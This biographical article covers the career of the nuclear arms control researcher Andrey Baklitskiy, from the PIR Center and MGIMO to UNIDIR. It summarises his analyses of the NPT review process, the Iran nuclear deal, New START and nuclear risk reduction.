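# Andrey Baklitskiy: a career in nuclear policy from the PIR Center and MGIMO to UNIDIR

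## How did Baklitskiy enter the nuclear field, and what did he do at the PIR Center?

Andrey Baklitskiy (Андрей Баклицкий; also spelled Andrei or Andrey Baklitsky) is a Senior Researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. He works on nuclear risk reduction and nuclear arms control, according to his UNIDIR staff profile.

Baklitskiy began with nonproliferation, the effort to stop more states, or armed groups, from acquiring nuclear weapons. Its legal foundation is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They are called the P5 because they are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council. All other members renounce nuclear weapons, and Article VI commits every member to pursue negotiations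 on nuclear disarmament in good faith. *A Ray of Hope amid Nuclear Clouds*, published in Security Index in 2015, put the treaty's membership that year at 191 states. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan had never signed it, and North Korea had withdrawn. Members meet every five years to review the treaty, and they decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a final document.

Arms control covers agreed limits on weapons and agreed rules for declaring, inspecting and using them. New START, the US-Russian treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces, took effect in February 2011 and was set to expire in February 2026. Arguments about such treaties usually concern nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation, and strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for more arms. States disagree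 about what strategic stability requires. Nuclear risk reduction has the more modest aim of making the use of nuclear weapons less likely while they still exist. Much of the discussion takes place outside official negotiations, in "track 2" talks among experts or "track 1.5" talks that officials attend informally.

Baklitskiy spent the first part of his career at the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank founded by Vladimir Orlov that specialises in nonproliferation and global security. He worked on its projects on the future of the NPT, Iran's nuclear programme and a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

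### From colonial history to nuclear weapons

In February 2025, Baklitskiy described how he came to the field in *«Без галстука» № 75 с Андреем Баклицким* ("Without a Tie, No. 75, with Andrey Baklitskiy"), part of a PIR Center series of informal interviews with people who had helped to build the centre. At school he had considered becoming a lawyer, but his love of history led him instead to the Faculty of International Relations at Ural State University in Yekaterinburg. The faculty had grown out of the history department, and he liked that he could combine history with foreign languages there.

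Baklitskiy studied regional studies, specialising in Spain and Latin America, and spent an exchange year at the University of Seville. He wrote his thesis on the colonial rivalry between Spain and Britain in Latin America from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century. During his degree he also completed a course in simultaneous interpreting to and from Spanish. He worked briefly as an interpreter during the construction of a new unit at a power station in the Urals, and said he might have made interpreting his career if things had gone differently.

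His biographies name Ural Federal University because Ural State University later merged with the local polytechnic to form it. They give his degree as a "specialist diploma", the long single degree that Russian universities traditionally awarded, usually after five years, before they split their courses into bachelor's and master's programmes. UNIDIR and PIR Center's December 2025 profile, *Baklitskiy, Andrey A*, both treat it as equivalent to an MA.

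Baklitskiy's interest shifted to nuclear weapons because of Dmitry Pobedash, whom he ranks among the best teachers he ever had. He then went to a Model UN in Tyumen, a conference where students represent countries. He calls it probably the most successful trip of his life, because he met people there who were already working on nuclear questions. Through them he came to the Tomsk summer schools on nonproliferation, a long-running programme that Saveliy Volfson and Larisa Deriglazova led with help from a group of graduate students. He said the Tomsk community launched many careers in the nuclear field, including his own.

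Few organisations in any country work on these questions, so he soon heard of the PIR Center. It accepted him as an intern on his second attempt, and he stayed. He says he began working professionally in 2011, the year New START entered into force, and remembers that year as a time of optimism about arms control and disarmament.

### His posts at the PIR Center

His early work was largely editorial and technical. He launched the centre's new website and edited its electronic bulletins. He was Internet Project Director in December 2012, when the PIR Center's *Ten Steps toward a Weapons of Mass Destruction-Free Zone* (2013), which he edited, went to press. The European Leadership Network's biography, *Andrey Baklitskiy*, lists two more posts without dates: director of the information programme, and editor-in-chief of the monthly e-bulletin *Yaderny Kontrol* ("Nuclear Control"). A periodical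 of the same name was already publishing articles on nonproliferation in 1995.

By early 2014 he was coordinating the programme "Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation", and by April 2015 he was its director, a post he still held in April 2016. By 2015 he was also a research fellow at the Diplomatic Academy of the Russian Foreign Ministry. He later became a consultant to the PIR Center, and a biography on its site still listed him as one in March 2022. Global Governance Forum's *Andrey Baklitskiy* shows that he held this role alongside his later post at MGIMO University. He has been on the PIR Center's Advisory Board since 2024.

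Looking back, he singled out three subjects from those years: unofficial talks about a possible agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, and the NPT review process. The Middle East zone came first in his publications. The subjects overlapped considerably, and a dispute over the zone caused the 2015 NPT Review Conference, which he attended, to fail.

### A zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East

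Iran proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East in 1974, and the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution supporting the idea that year. In 1990 Egypt proposed extending the ban to chemical and biological weapons. The 1995 NPT conference called for such a zone as part of the deal to extend the treaty indefinitely. In 2010 the treaty's members agreed to hold a conference on the zone in 2012, but it did not take place. Anyone working on the subject had to find a way to start negotiations even though Israel, the only state in the region with nuclear weapons, would neither join the NPT nor discuss its arsenal. Egypt and Syria were also withholding commitments on chemical and biological weapons until Israel disarmed.

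The White Paper that Baklitskiy edited was the PIR Center's answer. The centre produced 1,000 copies with support from the British Foreign Office. The booklet shows what Baklitskiy was working on, but it is poor evidence of what he thought, because its recommendations are the centre's and it also collects the views of diplomats and experts who disagree with one another.

The ten steps put easier commitments before a treaty. All participants would first promise not to attack, or threaten to attack, one another's declared nuclear facilities. The promise would cover cyberattacks, since the Stuxnet computer virus had recently disabled about a thousand uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It would protect only facilities under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, giving governments that wanted protection a reason to let in the agency's inspectors, who check civil nuclear programmes.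 The next steps would gradually bring all nuclear facilities in the region under safeguards, then commit every state to the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

The centre proposed a regional ban on missiles with a range above 3,500 kilometres. No state in the region had intercontinental missiles, and a range of 1,500 kilometres was enough to hit any target there, so the centre judged that governments would give up little while gaining some practice in verification. Israel would have had to end its Jericho-3 programme. The centre also proposed a permanent regional body for confidence-building, ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests, shared control of nuclear fuel production, and early warning of nuclear accidents. An intergovernmental commission would draft the treaty on the zone, and all states would join the conventions on chemical and biological weapons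 while the commission worked.

The hardest point was Israel's Dimona facility. Orlov acknowledged in the White Paper that the plan could not work unless Israel placed Dimona under safeguards, though he thought it unreasonable to insist that Israel declare its whole arsenal. Israel's stated position was that the peace process had to progress first. The ten steps offered Israel some inducements, such as extra time before it had to apply the Additional Protocol, but they did not remove that condition.

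### The 2015 NPT Review Conference

The White Paper warned that lack of progress on the zone would damage the 2015 Review Conference. Baklitskiy had attended the preparatory meetings in 2013 and 2014, and he was in New York from April to May 2015, when the conference failed. He wrote two articles about it, the longer of which is an eyewitness account in the PIR Center's journal, Security Index.

He reported that few people had expected much from the meeting. Russia and the United States were at odds over Ukraine, and on the third day US Secretary of State John Kerry accused Russia of violating a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The P5 still agreed on a joint statement and kept their quarrel from taking over the meeting. The dispute over disarmament looked like a greater threat to the meeting. About 160 states backed the Humanitarian Initiative, a campaign for disarmament based on the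 catastrophic effects of any nuclear explosion, while the P5 insisted on moving step by step. The disarmament talks seemed so bleak that delegates discussed in the corridors how to save the Middle East text as a separate document.

On disarmament, the two camps moved towards a compromise: the P5 accepted language on humanitarian consequences, and the other states gave up fixed deadlines. Nobody liked the result much, but in Baklitskiy's judgement no government was prepared to take the blame for a failure over Article VI. The Middle East section called for the UN Secretary-General to convene the delayed conference by 1 March 2016, which would have taken that decision away from Russia, Britain and the United States. On 22 May the US Under Secretary of State, Rose Gottemoeller, rejected the draft, and Britain and Canada supported her. The review conference formally closed three hours later.

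Baklitskiy attributed the US objection to Israel's interests and gave Russia much of the credit for the Middle East text. He was well placed to follow events but not detached from them, since the founder of his institute was a member of the Russian delegation. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Review Conference Outcome a Warning Sign* (2015), a statement the Washington organisation issued on the day the review conference ended, also singled out the process for convening the Middle East conference. It gave more weight than he did to the dispute over the slow pace of disarmament.

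Baklitskiy wrote his second article for American readers. *The 2015 NPT Review Conference and the Future of the Nonproliferation Regime* (Baklitskiy, 2015) argued that the conference's failure did not mean the treaty was collapsing. Four of the nine review conferences since 1970 had ended without a final document. Non-nuclear states were making the same charges against the P5 that the political scientist Joseph Nye had described in 1985, yet the members had extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. The treaty had also survived earlier confrontations between Moscow and Washington. Most members wanted nonproliferation for their own security, and breaking the rules had serious consequences.

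He did worry that governments were becoming less willing to compromise. Frustrated governments might take their demands to the UN General Assembly or to a special conference, where a majority could decide. He expected this to backfire, and his main example was the Middle East. The New York draft had required consensus at the planned conference, which would have given Israel a veto over anything substantial. Arab states could win a General Assembly vote without that requirement, so they could drop it. The resolution would pass, but Israel, the participant the conference needed most, would find it even less acceptable than the failed draft and would not attend.

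He applied the same reasoning to a treaty banning nuclear weapons, arguing that the nuclear-weapon states and their allies would stay away and the divide would widen. He advised the Humanitarian Initiative to develop credible disarmament proposals for the short and medium term, which he thought it lacked. He also told the nuclear-weapon states not to dismiss the humanitarian argument, and to discuss openly which steps they could take and what security conditions they would need.

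His forecasts about participation held up well. In 2017 a UN conference adopted a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, and none of the nuclear-weapon states took part. The conference on the Middle East zone remained on hold for longer. The Non-Aligned members of the NPT were still asking for the postponed 2012 meeting in 2018, according to a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Arab states then went to the General Assembly, as he had said they might, and a conference opened in New York in November 2019 without Israel or the United States. He also predicted that these moves would weaken the NPT, which is much harder to establish. Their supporters would answer that the consensus route had produced no conference since 2010.

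### The Iran agreement

While the talks in New York were failing, negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme were close to success. Iran had built the capacity to enrich uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or, if carried further, material for a bomb. Iran said its programme was peaceful. The P5+1 (the P5 and Germany) wanted limits and inspections to make this verifiable, and Iran wanted an end to sanctions. The two sides reached an interim agreement in November 2013.

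That same month the PIR Center and the Near East South Asia Center for Strategic Studies in Washington set up a Russian-US working group to support the negotiations. It met in Gstaad, Switzerland, in January 2014. A wider group, with experts from 15 countries including Iran, met in Bangkok in February and in Moscow in May. Baklitskiy edited the resulting volume, the PIR Center's *Iran in the Regional and Global Perspective* (2015), and wrote up the discussions. He noted that his summaries followed the general line of debate and did not represent a consensus.

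According to his memo on the Gstaad meeting, the Russian and American participants agreed that Iran should be able to enrich uranium, with caps on its stocks and capacity. They also agreed that it should modify its heavy-water reactor at Arak to produce less plutonium, the other material for a bomb, and should have no plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. They wanted no new nuclear sanctions during the talks. They thought the IAEA should investigate the suspicion that Iran had once worked on a weapon, but if past activities were the only issue left, it might be acceptable to overlook them.

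The ban on attacking safeguarded facilities and shared ownership of fuel production, both ideas from the White Paper on the Middle East zone, also came up again. Shared ownership would now take the form of a company built on Iran's enrichment plants, in which neighbouring states would hold stakes and board seats.

The volume also contains a short piece by Baklitskiy himself, "Securing the Gains under the Negative Scenario", on what governments should do if the talks failed. He argued that more sanctions would follow if Iran was blamed, but that if the United States or another Western country was blamed, the P5+1 could split and part of the sanctions regime could collapse. In either case, he thought Iran would probably stay in the NPT and limit any new enrichment to avoid crossing the line at which Israel had threatened to act. The other side could respond by keeping some basic sanctions relief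 in place.

He also thought that if the talks failed, the parties could make smaller deals on single issues, because the negotiators' rule that nothing was settled until everything was settled would no longer apply. He gave Arak as an example, since the two sides' views on it were already close.

The negotiators did not need the fallback, because in July 2015 they concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, cut the number of its centrifuges, modify the Arak reactor and accept closer inspection. In return, the UN, the European Union and the United States lifted nuclear sanctions. Much of this resembles what the Gstaad group had favoured, but that doesn't prove the group influenced the agreement, since the official negotiators were working through the same problems.

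Nine months later Baklitskiy and Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute in Washington wrote a paper for the Valdai Discussion Club, a Russian forum, on how the agreement might fail. They led different sections and did not necessarily agree on every point. In *The Iranian Deal*, Baklitskiy and Weitz (2016) pointed out that the JCPOA was not a treaty. In their reading, even the Security Council resolution endorsing it did not legally oblige the participants to keep their promises, and the agreement would last as long as each of them found it useful.

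Baklitskiy and Weitz saw the coming US presidential election as a serious threat, because every remaining Republican candidate was dissatisfied with the deal. The United States had already left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which was legally binding. In Iran, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had the final word, and he had threatened to stop implementing the deal if anyone imposed new sanctions under any pretext. But when the United States imposed sanctions over Iran's missiles in January 2016, Iran responded only by launching more missiles. Baklitskiy and Weitz took this as a sign that Khamenei would keep to the deal as long as it served Iran's main interests.

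They argued that the agreement could survive if the United States withdrew. The end of UN and EU sanctions might be reason enough for Iran to stay, and the other parties could shield their companies from US penalties, as the EU had done in a dispute over Cuba. They also urged everyone to keep disagreements away from the Security Council, because any P5 state could use a referral there to restore UN sanctions under the "snapback" mechanism, and nobody could reverse the step.

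The United States withdrew from the JCPOA in 2018, under a Republican president. Iran initially stayed in but began to exceed the agreement's limits. Hopes that the remaining parties could make up for the American departure proved too optimistic, and by 2020 the agreement was at risk of collapse, according to the PIR Center (2021). Some experts still thought it could be repaired. In the Luxembourg Forum's *Restoring the Effectiveness of the JCPOA*, three Russian specialists judged nearly all the steps Washington and Tehran had taken since the withdrawal to be reversible.

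Baklitskiy told the PIR Center in February 2025 that whenever he came across the subject, he felt sad about how things could have been and how they had turned out. UN sanctions on Iran returned that September, after Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback.

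## What did he work on at the Diplomatic Academy, CSIS and MGIMO?

By 2018 Baklitskiy had begun to write about the nuclear relationship between Russia and the United States, which became his main subject over the next few years. He held three research posts in this period, two at Russian Foreign Ministry institutions and one in Washington.

### The three posts

The Diplomatic Academy post, which he held by 2015, came first. His biographies place him in its Center for Global Trends and International Organizations.

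He was a visiting fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, from September 2019 to January 2020, according to the CSIS notice for his report *The Prospects for U.S.-Russian Arms Control*. An undated University of Oslo biography lists CSIS as a past post and the Diplomatic Academy as a current one, so he either kept the academy post while in Washington or returned to it afterwards.

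By October 2020 he was a senior research fellow at MGIMO, the Moscow State Institute of International Relations. MGIMO is the Foreign Ministry's university and trains many of Russia's diplomats. Bondarenko (2025), in *I Trained With Russian Diplomats. I Can Tell You How They Work*, recalled being taught realpolitik and reading a lot of theorists such as Hans Morgenthau and Kenneth Waltz. Her account of the teaching is hostile, and Baklitskiy worked in a research department, the Institute for International Studies.

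Sources differ on which center of that institute he belonged to. In October 2020 he signed a paper as a member of its Center for Euro-Atlantic Security, while the undated Global Governance Forum biography lists him in its Center for Advanced American Studies. He probably moved from one to the other, but no dated source confirms it.

He taught courses on nuclear nonproliferation and emerging technologies at MGIMO and the Diplomatic Academy. He also wrote columns for the Russian newspapers RBC and Kommersant.

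### From nonproliferation to arms control

In February 2018 he wrote an early article on the new subject with Olga Oliker of CSIS, and the two discussed it on the think tank's podcast, Russian Roulette. The Trump administration had claimed in its review of nuclear policy that Russia might use a small nuclear strike to make an opponent back down, and had proposed new low-yield weapons in response. Baklitskiy and Oliker called this "a dangerous solution to a nonexistent problem".

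The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of breaking it with the 9M729 cruise missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew in August 2019, a month before Baklitskiy arrived at CSIS. As CISAC's *As US-Russian Arms Control Faces Expiration, Sides Face Tough Choices* pointed out, that left New START as the only agreement limiting the two countries' nuclear weapons. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and would lapse in February 2021 unless both governments agreed to extend it by up to five years.

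Baklitskiy gave a talk at CSIS in January 2020. According to the announcement, preserved by Russia Matters, he started from the premise that any government in Moscow or Washington would have to manage its relations with a nuclear-armed rival, and that this would require some arms control, formal or informal. Some experts in both capitals doubted that further agreements were possible or even necessary. Baklitskiy's CSIS report followed in June and covered the surviving agreements, the American idea of three-way talks with China, and possible subjects for future negotiations.

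### "Start with small steps"

Baklitskiy developed a practical programme for arms control with Alexandra Bell, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, and Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment. Their article, *To Reboot Arms Control, Start with Small Steps*, appeared on the American defence news site Defense One on 19 October 2020. All three belonged to the Körber Strategic Stability Initiative, a project on the future of arms control run by two German organisations, the foundation Körber-Stiftung and IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg.

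Baklitskiy, Bell and Zhao put the extension of New START first, and then wanted governments to stop arguing about who should take part in talks. The United States insisted on talks with Russia and China, China wanted Britain and France included, and Russia thought only two-way talks were realistic in the short term. They answered that no single format was necessary. Russia and the United States could negotiate over long-range nuclear weapons by themselves, China could join them on missile defence and space, and a larger group could discuss new technologies.

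They also suggested that agreements could cover nuclear and non-nuclear weapons together. China had far fewer nuclear weapons than the other two countries but more land-based conventional missiles, so a purely nuclear agreement would leave out much of what worried each side. Because the three governments were blaming one another, they proposed that Germany bring experts together to examine specific ideas.

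Their immediate measures were more modest:

- Governments should recruit and train negotiators. Russia and the United States had held no formal talks for a decade, and other countries had even less experience.
- The P5 should all have crisis hotlines and notify one another of missile launches. Russia already had such arrangements with the United States, and some with China.
- All nuclear powers should reaffirm their moratorium on nuclear test explosions, and the United States and China should ratify the treaty banning them.

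The argument for starting with these measures is that most of them did not depend on settling the big disputes first. Trained staff would be useful whatever the eventual format, and a hotline can prevent a misunderstanding even between governments that distrust each other. The last item, ratifying the test ban, fits the title less well. It needs two-thirds of the US Senate, and Baklitskiy wrote two weeks later that the Democrats could not reach that number for treaties with Russia under any election result. Russia withdrew its own ratification of the test ban in November 2023.

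### Four sets of talks at once

Later that October Baklitskiy published a much more detailed plan, *Russian-U.S. Strategic Stability Talks* (2020), with Sarah Bidgood of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California and Oliver Meier of IFSH. They published it through the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German experts set up in 2013. IFSH, the Arms Control Association and the Moscow research institute IMEMO coordinate the commission, and the German Foreign Office supports it. Baklitskiy was still a member after he joined UNIDIR.

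Russian and American officials had been meeting since September 2017 without result. In October 2020 the United States offered to extend New START if both sides froze their total number of warheads and accepted intrusive inspections where warheads are made. Russia eventually accepted a one-year extension and a political promise to freeze, but not the inspections. Baklitskiy, Bidgood and Meier thought disagreement over the agenda caused much of the trouble. Some American officials wanted to talk only about nuclear weapons, while some Russian officials wanted to include everything that affected the nuclear balance.

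They proposed four parallel negotiations:

| Track | Subject | A possible result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long-range offensive weapons, nuclear and conventional | Keep the New START ceilings and decide how to count new types of weapon |
| 2 | Shorter-range systems | Limit where each side deploys missiles that the INF Treaty had banned |
| 3 | Space and missile defence | Ban tests that destroy satellites |
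| 4 | Risk reduction | Agree not to attack nuclear command systems |

Each track would produce its own agreement as soon as one was ready, which avoided the all-or-nothing rule of the Iran talks. The three authors accepted that the tracks would affect one another, since Russia was unlikely to cut its missiles while the United States was building more defences against them. But they saw no reason to delay a measure against accidental war because of a dispute about interceptors.

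In the second track, they tried to give each side something to gain. Russia had more short-range nuclear weapons, which the United States wanted to limit. The United States kept about 150 nuclear bombs in Europe and was planning a new nuclear cruise missile for its ships, which Russia wanted to limit. Negotiators could begin by exchanging information, pausing new deployments and keeping warheads apart from their missiles.

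They supported the plan with two precedents. In 1985 American and Soviet negotiators opened parallel talks on long-range weapons, intermediate-range missiles and space. This precedent fits well, because the talks produced the INF Treaty in 1987 while the other subjects were still unresolved. The second precedent is weaker. The two countries agreed on a draft ban on radiological weapons shortly before they signed the SALT II arms treaty in 1979, but the timing doesn't show that one helped the other, and the ban never became a treaty.

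Later events went against several of the proposals. Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a missile test in November 2021. The following April, the United States promised not to carry out such tests, but only on its own behalf. The paper had described a limited chance to control intermediate-range missiles while Russia had deployed only a few. In November 2024 Russia fired a new one, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine, and in August 2025 it ended its moratorium on deploying such missiles.

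Baklitskiy also belonged to track 2 groups on US-Russian relations, according to the European Leadership Network, and was an expert of the Valdai Discussion Club. Valdai is closer to the Russian state than the two German-backed groups, and President Vladimir Putin speaks at its annual meeting.

### The extension of New START

Baklitskiy wrote commentaries on the future of New START for the Carnegie Endowment. The first, *Will U.S. Election Herald the Return of Arms Control?* (2020), came out on the day of the US presidential election. He expected Joe Biden to extend the treaty without conditions, since Biden had promised to do so and would have only two weeks to act after taking office. Donald Trump, if re-elected, would have negotiators in place and an easier time in the Senate, but Baklitskiy thought American demands for a freeze and intrusive inspections would probably prevent an agreement.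 Even under Biden he foresaw only "a temporary calm before the storm", because the treaty could not run beyond 2026.

After Biden won, the two governments extended the treaty for the full five years. In *A New Start for Arms Control?* (2021), Baklitskiy called this the first and easiest step in rebuilding arms control, and he wanted talks on the next agreement to begin immediately. New American administrations usually take years to confirm officials and write strategy documents, and he warned that Trump, or someone with a similar approach, might win in 2024, which would bring the real deadline forward. Biden had already appointed two experienced arms control officials who did not need Senate approval, so the governments could at least start exchanging information.

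He also found Russia's behaviour encouraging. Both chambers of its parliament had unanimously approved the extension in a single day, which he took as proof that arms control mattered to the country's leaders. He added that this goodwill could easily be destroyed. The commentary was part of a project run with the US embassy in Russia, cooperation that would have been unlikely a year or so later.

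### What a new treaty would have to cover

A month after the extension, an academic journal accepted *Solving the Strategic Equation*, his most technical work of the period. The title refers to the Russian government's position that negotiators should consider every weapon that affects the nuclear balance, including defensive and non-nuclear ones. The paper addresses two of the hardest parts of that approach.

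One subject he worked on was missile defence, which worries Russia because a country that could stop most incoming missiles would have less to fear from retaliation. The best-known American system consisted of 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Baklitskiy thought Russia should worry less about these interceptors. They had succeeded in only 11 of 19 tests since 1999, and they were so popular in Congress that no administration was likely to limit them.

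He was more concerned about mobile interceptors on warships. The US Navy expected to have 48 suitable ships by late 2021 and planned for 65 by 2025, although Congress had cut some of the funding. In November 2020 one of its newer interceptors had destroyed a target representing an intercontinental missile, and the United States planned to buy more than 300 of these interceptors. He proposed limits on the number and performance of ship-based interceptors, and perhaps on their export. He wanted both countries to avoid missile defences in space altogether.

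The other part was long-range conventional weapons, which can be accurate enough to hit nuclear command posts. Baklitskiy drew on a pair of 1991 promises in which the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to deploy no more than 880 long-range nuclear cruise missiles at sea. The Americans planned to have 637 and the Soviets only 100, so the equal ceiling preserved a very unequal balance. He suggested similar lopsided limits for conventional cruise missiles, but admitted that the United States had little reason to discuss them because it was ahead and also had China's missiles to consider.

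He concluded that none of this would be easy, and he doubted that even the existing limits on nuclear forces would last another five years. In 2025 Trump announced Golden Dome, a missile defence programme that includes interceptors in space.

### The end of New START

The talks Baklitskiy had called for began in July 2021, when Russian and American officials held the first meeting of a new Strategic Stability Dialogue. At the second meeting, they agreed to set up two working groups. The United States suspended the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. A year later, Russia suspended its participation in New START but promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits. In June 2023, the United States offered talks without preconditions on what should follow the treaty, but by late November Russia had shown no sign of accepting, according to the Deep Cuts Commission.

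These events count against his hopeful reading of the Russian parliament's vote. In 2021 he criticised the Trump administration for using New START to extract concessions on other matters. *Future Formats of Arms Control* (2025), a Deep Cuts paper, found that Russia had since used arms control in much the same way, to try to influence American policy. His warning about the calendar was more accurate, because Trump returned to office in January 2025 with about a year left on the treaty and no talks on a successor under way.

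That September Putin offered to keep to the limits for one more year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump replied that it "sounds like a good idea to me" (*Can Trump Revive the Strategic Arms Control System He Helped Wreck?*, 2025). New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. A month later, in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, Albertson (2026) argued for a new treaty between the two countries, built around inspections and information sharing instead of numerical limits.

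## What does he do at UNIDIR, and what has he argued there?

After MGIMO, Baklitskiy joined UNIDIR, an autonomous institute within the UN, where he leads the work on nuclear risk reduction in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme. UNIDIR publishes research on disarmament and brings experts and diplomats together, but does not negotiate treaties. Governments fund most of its work through voluntary contributions, so its researchers also have to raise money.

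His biographies do not say when he moved from MGIMO to UNIDIR, but it was between October 2020, when he signed a paper as an MGIMO researcher, and 2024, the date of his first report in *Nuclear weapons risk reduction*, a list of UNIDIR publications that goes back to 2020. *Nuclear risk-reduction and disarmament*, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's notice for a webinar on whether nuclear-armed states should promise never to use nuclear weapons first, still placed him at MGIMO. He spoke for UNIDIR at a later panel, *What's Next for Nuclear Risk Reduction*, alongside Alexandra Bell, his co-author from 2020, who was by then a Deputy Assistant Secretary at the US State Department. His UNIDIR staff page listed him as a Senior Researcher as of September 2026.

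### Working for "193 bosses"

Baklitskiy told PIR Center in February 2025 that the job was much like his earlier ones, involving research, events, talks, interviews and fundraising. He enjoyed meeting representatives of so many countries, but said he was not used to the way anyone working in the UN system has "193 bosses", one for each member state.

Baklitskiy wanted researchers to know the official system from the inside and still offer new ideas, though he admitted this was hard. Taking part in official meetings teaches a researcher how governments reach decisions and what they are likely to accept. But a researcher who fully adopts officials' way of thinking will end up advising governments to carry on as before, which he said there is little need for.

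He also warned young researchers that their professional judgement might one day contradict accepted opinion or the statements of public officials. Deciding what to do then can be very hard, and he suggested that people who want to avoid such situations might prefer another field. He did not give an example from his own career.

UNIDIR states in its publications that the views in them are not necessarily its own. Baklitskiy's two main publications there both include this notice, but only the later one presents his own views.

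### The Montreux retreat

In 2023 UNIDIR invited 14 senior experts from the P5 to a two-day retreat in Montreux, Switzerland. Some were former officials, but none represented a government. *Nuclear Risks* (Baklitskiy and Opatowski, 2024) summarises the discussions, and UNIDIR posted it in January 2025. Baklitskiy's co-author, Sarah Ruth Opatowski, was a research assistant in the same programme.

The retreat followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The report therefore refers to "a French expert" or "some participants". Their opinions should not be taken as Baklitskiy's, and they are not government positions. The 14 participants came from five countries, so each national group was very small.

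Baklitskiy and Opatowski give their own views mainly in the introduction. They call disarmament the ultimate way to deal with nuclear danger and want governments to reduce the risk of nuclear use in the meantime. They also argue that governments will struggle to work together on this while they disagree about what the risks are and what causes them.

The participants worked with four types of nuclear use, which came from a 2019 UNIDIR study by Wilfred Wan:

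- Doctrinal use: a government uses nuclear weapons as its declared policy provides, usually in retaliation.
- Escalatory use: a government brings nuclear weapons into a crisis or a war, whether or not its doctrine provides for this.
- Unauthorised use: rogue officials or armed groups use a weapon, which could be stolen or homemade.
- Accidental use: a technical fault or human error sets off a weapon.

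The types overlap. French policy, for example, allows for a nuclear strike from the air as a "final warning" to an enemy that threatens France's vital interests. Such a strike would both follow French doctrine and escalate a war.

Participants also recognised that deterrence depends on some risk, because a threat of retaliation deters no one if it could never be carried out. Governments that talk about reducing nuclear risk therefore usually mean particular risks, often those an adversary creates.

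### What each national group feared

The Russian experts feared a disarming strike, an attack that would destroy so much of Russia's nuclear force that it could not retaliate. They expected an attacker to combine nuclear and conventional weapons, so they wanted arms control to cover both. Baklitskiy had tried to solve the same problem in his 2021 article on missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. The experts also feared that a limited nuclear exchange would get out of control, and that armed groups would obtain nuclear material.

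The Americans worried more about a small attack than a massive one. They thought Moscow might use a few nuclear weapons to frighten NATO into ending its support for Ukraine, believing that Russia's arsenal would stop the United States from responding. They also feared that a war in Korea would pressure North Korea to use its weapons before it lost them.

Chinese experts were concerned about war between nuclear powers, miscalculation, and leaders who do not regard using nuclear weapons as irrational. They also saw a "grey zone" of proliferation in the partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, which includes nuclear-powered submarines. American modernisation also worried them because it appeared to make China's arsenal obsolete.

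The French and British groups focused more on the nuclear order as a whole. French experts thought governments were becoming less restrained, and they accused Russia of using deterrence offensively in Ukraine. British experts feared that regional conflicts would become harder to keep separate and that governments would depart from their published doctrines. They doubted, for instance, that China could always keep its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

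Some of these fears reinforce one another. A Chinese expert doubted that the United States would endanger itself for Taiwan. The American experts worried that Beijing might act on this belief and then discover that Washington was willing to fight. The two countries also misread each other's plans. Chinese specialists had once wrongly believed that the United States had a programme of conventional intercontinental missiles. The United States had thought much less about what deters China than about what deters Russia.

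### Why inadvertent escalation gets the most attention

Inadvertent escalation happens when a crisis becomes nuclear because governments misunderstand each other. One participant said it had become the main focus of many official initiatives, including the P5's talks.

There are practical reasons for this. Nuclear-armed states, whose cooperation is essential, can discuss misunderstandings without questioning their own weapons. They can clear up confusion about a particular exercise or launch without saying exactly when they would use nuclear weapons. The collapse of arms control treaties has also made misunderstandings more likely. Governments already know the remedies, such as hotlines, military contacts and advance notice of launches, and can use them without first settling their wider disputes.

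However, these reasons reflect what governments are willing to discuss more than how likely each kind of nuclear use is. A hotline will not stop a leader who has decided to attack. Participants at the same retreat reported that fear of intentional use was growing for the first time in a long while. Some thought certain nuclear-armed states had become willing to accept a higher risk of nuclear war for the sake of other security interests. Others worried that politicians had forgotten how destructive the weapons are.

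### What the participants proposed

Many of the more ambitious ideas ran into an objection or an obstacle:

| Proposal | Who would act | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out disarming strikes against Russia and China | United States | A Russian expert wanted to know exactly what this would mean |
| Publish a paper explaining the no-first-use policy | China | A Chinese expert asked the others, above all the United States, to be patient |
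| Exchange data to ease fears of a disarming strike | Russia and the United States | Other participants thought nobody could hide preparations for such a strike anyway |
| Discuss limiting nuclear weapons to a "sole purpose" | P5 | A French expert thought this would damage French strategy and might increase the risk |
| Keep channels on nuclear weapons open | Russia, the United States and NATO | Relations had become so bad that even this was ambitious |

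An American expert also suggested that China could publish a ten-year plan with limits on its arsenal and keep its nuclear and conventional launch sites apart. Another idea was a rule against nuclear exercises or tests of nuclear systems during a conventional war.

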